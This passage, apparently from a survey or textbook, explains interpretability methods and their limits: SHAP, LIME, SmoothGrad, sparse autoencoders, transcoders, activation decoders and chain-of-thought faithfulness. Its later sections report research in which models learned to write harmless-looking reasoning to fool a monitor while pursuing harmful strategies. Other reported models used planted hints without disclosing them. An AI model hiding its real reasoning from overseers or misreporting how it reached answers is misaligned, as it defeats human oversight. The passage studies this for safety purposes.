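| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

On five of the eight datasets, the linear model scored below 0.54, so it missed more than 46% of the variation in the network's output. The neural tree did better on every dataset except Ames Housing. Some of its advantage may come from flexibility alone, if the fit was measured on the same samples used to train the surrogate. The tree was also less stable on the digits, with a similarity of 0.82 between runs, and its gradual splits are harder to read than a list of coefficients.

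### Shapley values

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it, with $F$ for the set of all features, essentially as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only additive feature scores that satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

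For XOR at the input (1, 1), compared with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one, and 0 with both. Feature 1 therefore adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(0-1) = 0$$

Feature 2 also gets 0. These values are exact and add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is zero. But they don't show that changing either feature alone would flip the output.

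The zeros depend on the baseline. If we compare with the average output over all four combinations, $v$ is 0.5 with no features or one feature, and 0 with both. Each feature then gets −0.25.

With 30 features, an exact calculation requires evaluating more than a billion sets of features. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, turns the calculation into a LIME-style linear regression with different weights. It gives the most weight to samples that have almost all the features or almost none, because these best isolate the effect of adding a single feature. It also requires the scores to add up exactly. It usually fills in missing features by assuming that the features are independent, which is another approximation if they are not.

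### Errors in estimating Shapley values

The oldest way to estimate Shapley values is to average over a random sample of orderings. For XOR, every ordering gives 1 to the feature that comes first and −1 to the other. If feature 1 comes first in seven of ten sampled orderings, the estimates are 0.4 and −0.4, although both true values are 0. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that sampling orderings works for small or nearly linear models, and that regression gives much more accurate estimates for nonlinear ones.

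Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, measured this error on models small enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. They trained decision trees on six datasets with on/off features and ran the public SHAP software on 3,200 inputs. SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.53% of the inputs. For about 70% of the inputs, it put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order.

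In those numbers, a wrongly ordered pair counts the same whether its two exact values are far apart or almost equal. The test also used tree models instead of neural networks. It is good evidence that the details of a SHAP ranking can be unreliable, but weaker evidence that SHAP usually gets the most important features wrong.

A common fidelity score would not detect such errors. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) reports nearly perfect fidelity for explanations of power-system faults and building energy use. Its score for SHAP compares the network's output with the sum of the Shapley values. KernelSHAP forces the two to match, so the score should be nearly perfect however badly the method divides credit among the inputs. The wrong estimates of 0.4 and −0.4 for XOR would still score well,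 since they also add up to zero.

### Errors in reading exact Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva also make the stronger claim that even exact Shapley values mislead. In one of their examples, a model has three on/off features. It outputs the value of feature 2 when feature 1 is on and the value of feature 3 when feature 1 is off.

At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Features 1 and 2 are enough to guarantee that output, so Huang and Marques-Silva call feature 3 irrelevant, yet its exact Shapley value is 1/8. At (1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and features 1 and 2 are again enough to guarantee it, but the exact Shapley value of feature 1 is zero.

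They then checked all 65,536 possible functions of four on/off features. For 99.67% of the functions, some input gave an irrelevant feature a non-zero value. For 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Most of these functions are unlike anything a trained network would compute, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in practice.

One reply is that the Shapley values are correct but measure something different. They average over cases in which some features are unknown. If feature 1 is unknown, feature 3 may decide the output, and learning that feature 3 is on raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.75. The zero for feature 1 is also defensible, since switching it off at (1, 1, 1) leaves the output at 1.

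Another reply is that the examples are valid but the problem lies in $v$, not in Shapley's formula. Huang and Marques-Silva took this position themselves in *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), a follow-up with Olivier Létoffé. In the example, we could set $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. At (1, 0, 1), features 1 and 2 then get 1/2 each and feature 3 gets zero. At (1, 1, 1), feature 2 gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each.

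This seems the better diagnosis, but it is hard to act on, because checking whether a few features guarantee a large network's output is much harder than averaging over samples. As the example shows, a reader who takes a Shapley value of zero to mean that a feature plays no part is making a mistake that better estimation cannot fix.

### Smoothed gradients

Gradient maps often look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) proposed adding random noise to copies of the image and averaging the gradients:

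$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x+z_j), \qquad z_j \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the original researchers got sharper maps when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

The result is closely related to LIME. If we fit a linear model to the network's outputs on these noisy copies, with equal weights and unlimited samples, the slope for each pixel is

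$$\frac{\text{Cov}\big(f(x+z),\,z_i\big)}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(x+z)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

which is the smoothed gradient. (The equality is a standard property of the normal distribution.) A smoothed gradient therefore describes a linear stand-in for the network over a neighbourhood of width $\sigma$.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, analysed the choice of $\sigma$. They define the stability error by how much the maps change when one training example changes, and the fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed map and the raw gradient. They prove an upper limit on the first that falls as $\sigma$ grows, and an upper limit on the second of

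$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ depends on the size of the network's weights. Upper limits don't prove that the actual errors follow the same pattern, but the errors did so when Ye and Farnia measured them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

One test compared the 500 brightest pixels in the gradient maps of two ResNet50 networks trained on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs. Overlap was measured as the number of shared pixels divided by the number in either set. Smoothing with a $\sigma$ of 15% doubled the overlap from 0.06 to 0.12, but most of the brightest pixels still differed.

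Fidelity in this sense differs slightly from faithfulness, because the raw gradient can itself describe the network poorly. For example, the function $x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ is a straight line with the same tiny ripple as in the earlier example. Its raw slope swings between −9 and 11, but smoothing with $\sigma = 0.001$ gives a slope of 1, which summarizes the function much better.

Smoothing can also mislead by giving a nonzero slope where the function is flat. The function from the discussion of integrated gradients has a slope of zero at an input of 2. Smoothing with $\sigma = 1$ gives 0.14, because some of the noisy copies of the input fall between 0 and 1, where the function is still rising.

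Ye and Farnia suggest less smoothing for debugging a particular misclassification and more for learning about the world. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise added for smoothing pushes pixel values in some copies outside the valid range, for example by making a white pixel brighter than white. It estimates that these copies add noise of their own to almost every map, with a share as high as 12.6%.

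### Matching outputs for the wrong reasons

A surrogate can also match a network closely while misidentifying the causes of the network's decisions. Suppose a network recommends denying bail to everyone in one racial group and granting it to everyone else, and that neighbourhood correctly predicts whether a defendant is in that group 95% of the time. A surrogate that uses only neighbourhood will match the network's decision 95% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, its $R^2$ is 0.8, which is higher than linear LIME's on most of the datasets above.

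Sampling race and neighbourhood independently would reveal this surrogate's flaw, because it would match the network only half the time. But many of those samples would be combinations that are rare among real defendants, so fidelity on them partly reflects how the network treats unusual inputs. On realistic data, a surrogate can have high fidelity and still be wrong about what causes the network's predictions.

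Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, showed that someone could use this deliberately. They produced explanations that closely matched a bail model's decisions but left out race and gender, which the model relied on, and used features that people consider legitimate instead. In their user study with domain experts, such explanations made participants more willing to trust a model they had good reason to reject. Measuring fidelity would not have exposed the problem, because the explanations predicted the model's decisions well.

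Suppressor variables mislead readers about a feature that the network does use, whereas these explanations leave such a feature out.

### What no simple explanation can guarantee

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP and several other methods as versions of one procedure, which fits a simple model to the network over a chosen neighbourhood. Its no-free-lunch theorem concerns what happens outside that neighbourhood. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of simple models, and let

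$$d = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \text{error}(f, g, x)$$

be the smallest worst-case error that any of them can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least $d$. The reason is simple. Every model in the class must be wrong by at least $d$ somewhere, and we can choose a neighbourhood that includes that point.

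For linear models, $d$ is 0.25 for AND and 0.5 for XOR. The formula $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ matches AND at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but at (0, 0) it gives −1 instead of 0. The theorem is trivial if $d$ is zero, meaning that the network is as simple as the explanation. It also doesn't show that the second neighbourhood matters to anyone. A loan applicant who can only change their savings and debts needs an explanation that is accurate for those changes, and may not care whether it is accurate for others.

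*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) claims that scores from methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients may, on their own, be no better than guessing for inferring how a model's output responds to small changes in the input. The claim assumes that the scores are complete, meaning they add up to the difference from the baseline output, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of their scores. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that bend near the input, as neural networks can.

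An example with one feature shows why. Three functions can all equal 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 2, while near 2 one is rising, one is flat and one is falling. Completeness requires a score of 1 for all three, so the score can't be used to tell which function the model computes. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

The result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be smooth enough for its scores to be informative. It also doesn't apply to raw gradients, which are not complete and do measure the response to small changes. When the question is specific enough, the paper recommends testing the network directly by changing the input and recording the output. For XOR at (1, 1), this takes two queries, each with one feature switched off, and the output changes from 0 to 1 both times.

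## Approximate descriptions of a language model's internals

LIME and SHAP need only a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers study what happens in between by describing a language model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 2,304 of these numbers per token in its main stream of activations. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has numbers by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few features at a time.

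### From activations to latents

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a much longer list $z$ whose entries are mostly zero, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss as

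$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|a-\hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1\,\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values. Some newer designs instead limit the number of active latents directly. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma had 73,728 latents, of which 80 to 320 were active per token.

This loss does not measure whether the directions are meaningful. Researchers hope that a sum with so few terms can be accurate only if its directions match the features that the language model uses.

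Each latent also needs a name, which only approximates what the latent responds to. A statement such as "the legal-terms feature was active" therefore relies on two approximations, because the latents themselves only approximate the activations.

### From latents to words

There are too many latents to name by hand, so another language model usually names them. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a latent and asked for a short description, such as "math expressions". To score the description, they had a separate GPT-4o-mini use only that description to sort 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 random passages that didn't. The score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing would give 50%.

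This test rarely penalises a description for being too broad. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of a description that was too broad. The researchers were studying how a language model adds two numbers. One learned feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but from example passages they first thought it responded to any sum ending in 5. The sum of 37 and 58 also ends in 5 but wouldn't activate the feature. In the sorting test, every activating passage would contain a sum ending in 5 and hardly any random passage would, so the wrong description would probably score close to 100%.

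Ameisen and colleagues could correct such mistakes because they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. Nobody can list every possible reason for refusing a request, and the researchers expect labels for features that represent such reasons to be much worse.

### How the loss creates gaps in a feature

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that the sparsity penalty itself can make latents misleading when one feature implies another. For example, if a word is "short", then it starts with S.

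Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short". Suppose they are perpendicular and both have length 1. The activation for "sun" contains $g$, and the activation for "short" is $g + s$. Suppose also that every decoder direction has length 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by using longer directions and smaller latents.

One solution has a latent for $g$ and another for $s$. The alternative merges the two features in the second latent, whose direction becomes $(g+s)/\sqrt2$. Both solutions reconstruct both words perfectly, but the penalties differ:

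| Word | Separate latents | Penalty | Merged second latent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The loss therefore favours the merged solution. The encoder can produce it by using $g - s$ for the first latent, which gives 1 for "sun" and $1 - 1 = 0$ for "short". This latent would be named "starts with S", but it does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Designs that limit the number of active latents also favour the merged solution, since it needs one latent for "short" instead of two.

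Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in a case like this, and they also produced it in a small experiment with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but it learned the merged solution when one could occur only together with another. The general feature was present 25% of the time and the specific one 5% of the time, so merging would lower the average penalty from those two features only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.27, but this was enough to cause absorption.

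The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed its "starts with S" component, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the first letter, but that information came from the "short" latent rather than the "starts with S" latent.

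Absorption appeared in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent activates in its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, adds measures for partial absorption and for absorption by several latents.

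This matters most when someone uses a latent to monitor a model for bad behavior. A latent that seems to track deception could fail to fire on some kinds of deception. Someone reading the passages used to name it would not see these failures, because the passages include only text on which it fires.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which has the same formula as the $R^2$ used for LIME. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma, one standard design with 160 active latents reached 0.85, so it missed 15% of the variation in the activations.

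The part of the activations that the reconstruction misses could be noise or something the language model depends on. To find out, researchers put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version of this test, which divides the increase in the model's loss by the increase from replacing the activations with zeros.

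That score can make the damage look small, because replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros. The score is only $0.5/10 = 0.05$, but a rise of 0.5 in the loss means that the model gives the correct next token about 39% less probability, on a geometric average.

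Even a good reconstruction may use the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave four autoencoder designs 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active features.

When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which allows the same number of active latents for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

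These artificial features were independent, and Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations in real models to make recovery harder. Their experiment shows that explained variance is poor evidence that the latents are the right ones. It doesn't show what share of a real model's features an autoencoder finds, since nobody knows the true list. For someone studying rare behaviour, the bias towards common features may be the more serious problem.

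### Replacing part of the model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes one set of activations from another. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates one of these computations. It takes the input to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the two main kinds of component in a transformer, and predicts the MLP's output using a sparse list of features.

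Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The loss is the sum of squared errors across layers plus a sparsity penalty. They then built a replacement model by substituting a transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs and leaving the attention layers, which move information between tokens, unchanged.

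| Original model | Features in the largest transcoder | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

For the small model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues counted only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. This excluded easy tokens, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. On the prompts they counted, an average error of 11.5% per layer changed the answer half the time, partly because errors compound across layers.

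To explain a particular prompt, the researchers build a local version of the replacement model that adds back whatever the transcoder missed and keeps the attention patterns fixed at their original values. Its outputs match the original model's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is correct. The same is true of KernelSHAP's scores, which always add up to the right total. The corrections appear in the final diagram as error nodes, which influence other parts of the computation but are themselves unexplained.

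A better test is to change a feature and see whether the two models respond the same way. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better, but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and much worse at predicting their size. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful model of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors come from the local model freezing certain normalisation steps, which would be a fault in that model rather than in the features.

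The diagrams were better at predicting which features influence each other. Their estimates of influence between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching features off. For the addition 36 + 59, the diagram showed one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the total. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

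Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out some computations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the diagram showed that it chose "B" because a feature had marked B as the correct option. The diagram didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step depended on attention.

### New inputs

Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the original, and so could fail on unfamiliar inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, who build inherently interpretable language models, make the related point that a feature may help to reconstruct an activation without being a causal part of the computation (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026).

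The merged latent from the absorption example shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its training examples perfectly and still fail on other text. Let $g$ now stand for "American city" and $s$ for "New York". If the two always occur together in the training text, the autoencoder can reconstruct every example perfectly with a merged latent. Suppose the language model then reads about New York, a village in Lincolnshire, and represents the name without the feature for an American city, so the activation is $s$ alone. The encoder gives 0 for the first latent and 1.41 for the second, so the reconstruction is $g + s$. The error is as large as the activation, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model took the village for an American city.

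Some failures of this sort are easier to notice than a wrong feature with a convincing name. Ameisen and colleagues tried their method on a request for malware, with the letters scrambled to evade the model's safeguards. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Unusual prompts like this are often the ones people most want explained.

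### Scores from random transformers

If high scores for feature descriptions meant that a model had learned those features, a model that had learned nothing should score badly. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. In one control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word with fresh random noise, so the same word was represented differently each time it appeared.

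A language model wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in passages of text. For the largest model in the study, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers, while the control scored close to chance.

Latents from a random network can score well because the network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. A latent can therefore respond to a single word, and "the word 'purse'" can be an accurate description of it. The score measures how well the description fits the latent, not whether the latent reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues also show with toy examples that random networks may preserve or even strengthen sparse patterns already present in language, though they leave open which effect is responsible.

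However, in 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap for small models. In a study of chess games, Karvonen and colleagues extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may differ because its sparse patterns tend to correspond to meaning, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

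Heap and colleagues themselves found a difference that the scores missed. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity on token $t$. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In random models it generally stayed lower. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average scores can't certify that an autoencoder has found learned computations, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

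A year later, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The editing score below measures whether changing latents can switch Gemma's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer that people in Paris speak French. The two columns come from different autoencoder designs. Both use about 160 active latents, except for the frozen decoder's editing score, which uses at least that many.

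| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version's description score was also close to the trained one's, at 0.88 compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

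However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that starting value. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, was also free to learn. The fully frozen versions did much worse at reconstruction and noticeably worse at editing.

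The criticism is stronger for a test that uses the single latent that best identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment. The version with a completely frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Researchers can train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations instead of naming latents one at a time. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) applies this method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An encoder reduces each token's activations to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. A decoder, which starts as a copy of Llama, receives only these concepts and a question.

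Most of the training needs no questions at all. The researchers cut web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama reads the first two, the encoder summarises its activations on the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. If $\mathcal{E}(a)$ is the summary and $s_t$ the token at position $t$ in the third piece, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\ \mathcal{E}(a)\big)$$

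The decoder then learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as their marital status. For these questions, the researchers kept only conversations in which Llama answered consistently.

Training therefore rewards the decoder for correctly predicting text and answering questions about users, but not for correctly explaining why Llama did something, because nobody has a reliable set of such explanations. This is another objective mismatch. The decoder is also a fluent language model, so it can produce a plausible reason whether or not the activations support it.

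Adding a known concept to a model's activations can test whether a decoder reads them or invents its answers. Huang and colleagues added the direction for one of 58 concepts to Llama's activations while it processed the message "Hi.", which gave no clue to the concept, and asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. The decoder named the added concept much more often than Llama itself did, and more often than LatentQA, an earlier type of decoder without the short list of concepts. This is good evidence that the decoder reads activations, at least when they contain a single strong added direction. The activation oracle's poor results on distilled models suggest that naturally acquired habits may be harder to read.

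Details that the decoder couldn't easily guess are also informative. In another test, Llama had to give a prime number such as the 9,950th, and the prompt contained the answer as a "top-secret" shortcut. When asked whether Llama was using any shortcuts, the decoder mentioned a top-secret one in one sample, a detail that wasn't in the question. LatentQA once replied that the shortcut was a pre-calculated list of primes, which is plausible but wrong, since the prompt had supplied the answer. A decoder that always said "yes" would pass this test, so the test should also include prompts without a hint. Recovering the words of a prompt from activations is also easier than showing how the model used those words.

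A decoder can also miss things. When the researchers hid dangerous requests inside a story about a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. The researchers didn't count refusals or instructions for the action as recognition, so some answers counted as misses may still have hinted at the danger.

The list of concepts provides another check on the decoder's answers because it shows what information the decoder received. Llama's usual explanation for refusing harmful requests was the user's safety. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. They treat this as independent support because a separate procedure had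 written the descriptions.

The support is fairly weak. The description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active for many harmless requests as well. The question is also leading, because legal trouble is an obvious concern for a company's assistant to have on its own behalf. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even if Llama's activations represent legal matters, that doesn't show that they caused the refusal.

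There is better evidence for the cause of an arithmetic mistake. Llama often rates 9.11 as greater than 9.9. When asked what Llama was representing besides numbers, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Dates could explain the error because 9/11 comes after 9/9. Meng and colleagues had already found neurons related to dates in Llama and shown that suppressing them corrected the error. This tested the cause directly, which the decoder's answers and the concept descriptions could not do.

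## When a language model explains its own answer

Anyone can ask a language model how it reached an answer, without a tool for reading its activations. The reply is usually clear, but it may describe something the model didn't do. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out 36 + 59 along several parallel paths. When asked for its method, the model described the way schools teach addition, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

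A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model then uses this text as input when producing the answer, so the text can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward.

### What training rewards

In pretraining, usually one of several training stages, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. People usually mention carrying when they explain how they added numbers, so the model will mention it too, whatever method it uses to add them.

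In preference training, people or models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. These judges tend to favor clear, sensible explanations, but they have only the text and cannot check it against the computation that produced the answer.

In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model tries problems and earns a reward $R$ for a correct final answer. If $x$ is the prompt, $c$ the written reasoning and $a$ the answer, a basic version of the method shifts the weights $\theta$ in the direction

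$$R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(c,a \mid x) = R(a)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid x, c)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a text. A correct answer therefore makes the reasoning before it more likely, whatever that reasoning says. Suppose the prompt happens to contain the answer. One chain of thought admits to copying it, and another presents an invented derivation. Both earn the same reward.

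This is another objective mismatch, and rewarding reasoning that looks good can make it worse. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Baker and other researchers based part of the reward on a monitor's verdict about the models' reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

### The hint test

Researchers usually test written explanations by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed these steps:

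1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The share that does is the disclosure rate.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, then asked them new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy on these fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern but gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

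Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The researchers also trained models with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, and Young reports that these models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions in 2026. Hints in the form of text changed the answer 10,276 times, and the models disclosed them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and also depended on the hint:

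| Hint | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates came from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. Many chains of thought evidently mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

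Different versions of the test can therefore give very different results. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39% of hints in Anthropic's study, 59% in a study by Chua and Evans, and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints. Comparisons within one study are more informative. In Chua and Evans's study, DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, disclosed only 7%, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-R1, so reasoning training does not always make models less likely to disclose hints.

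Many users see only the final answer, which acknowledges hints much less often than the chain of thought does. In a rough count of keywords, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning, which could explain the gap even if models don't specifically suppress the acknowledgment, as Young suggests they do.

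### When the model would have given the answer anyway

A disclosure rate can also be low because the hint had no effect on many of the answers. Suppose a model chooses option C in 10% of runs without a hint and in 15% of runs with a hint for C, and it mentions the hint only when the hint changed its answer. Two thirds of the C answers in the hinted runs would have occurred anyway, so the model has no reason to mention the hint in those runs. The disclosure rate is 33%, even though the model disclosed the hint every time it made a difference.

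Keeping only the cases in which the answer changed doesn't solve this problem, because a model may also switch to C by chance when several answers have similar probabilities. Young fixed the random settings, which helps, but adding any sentence to the prompt can still change the answer in such cases.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, made two corrections. They used only questions that a model answered correctly in at least half of its attempts, and they measured

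$$\Delta = \text{rate of following the hint without disclosing it} - \text{rate of choosing that option with no hint}$$

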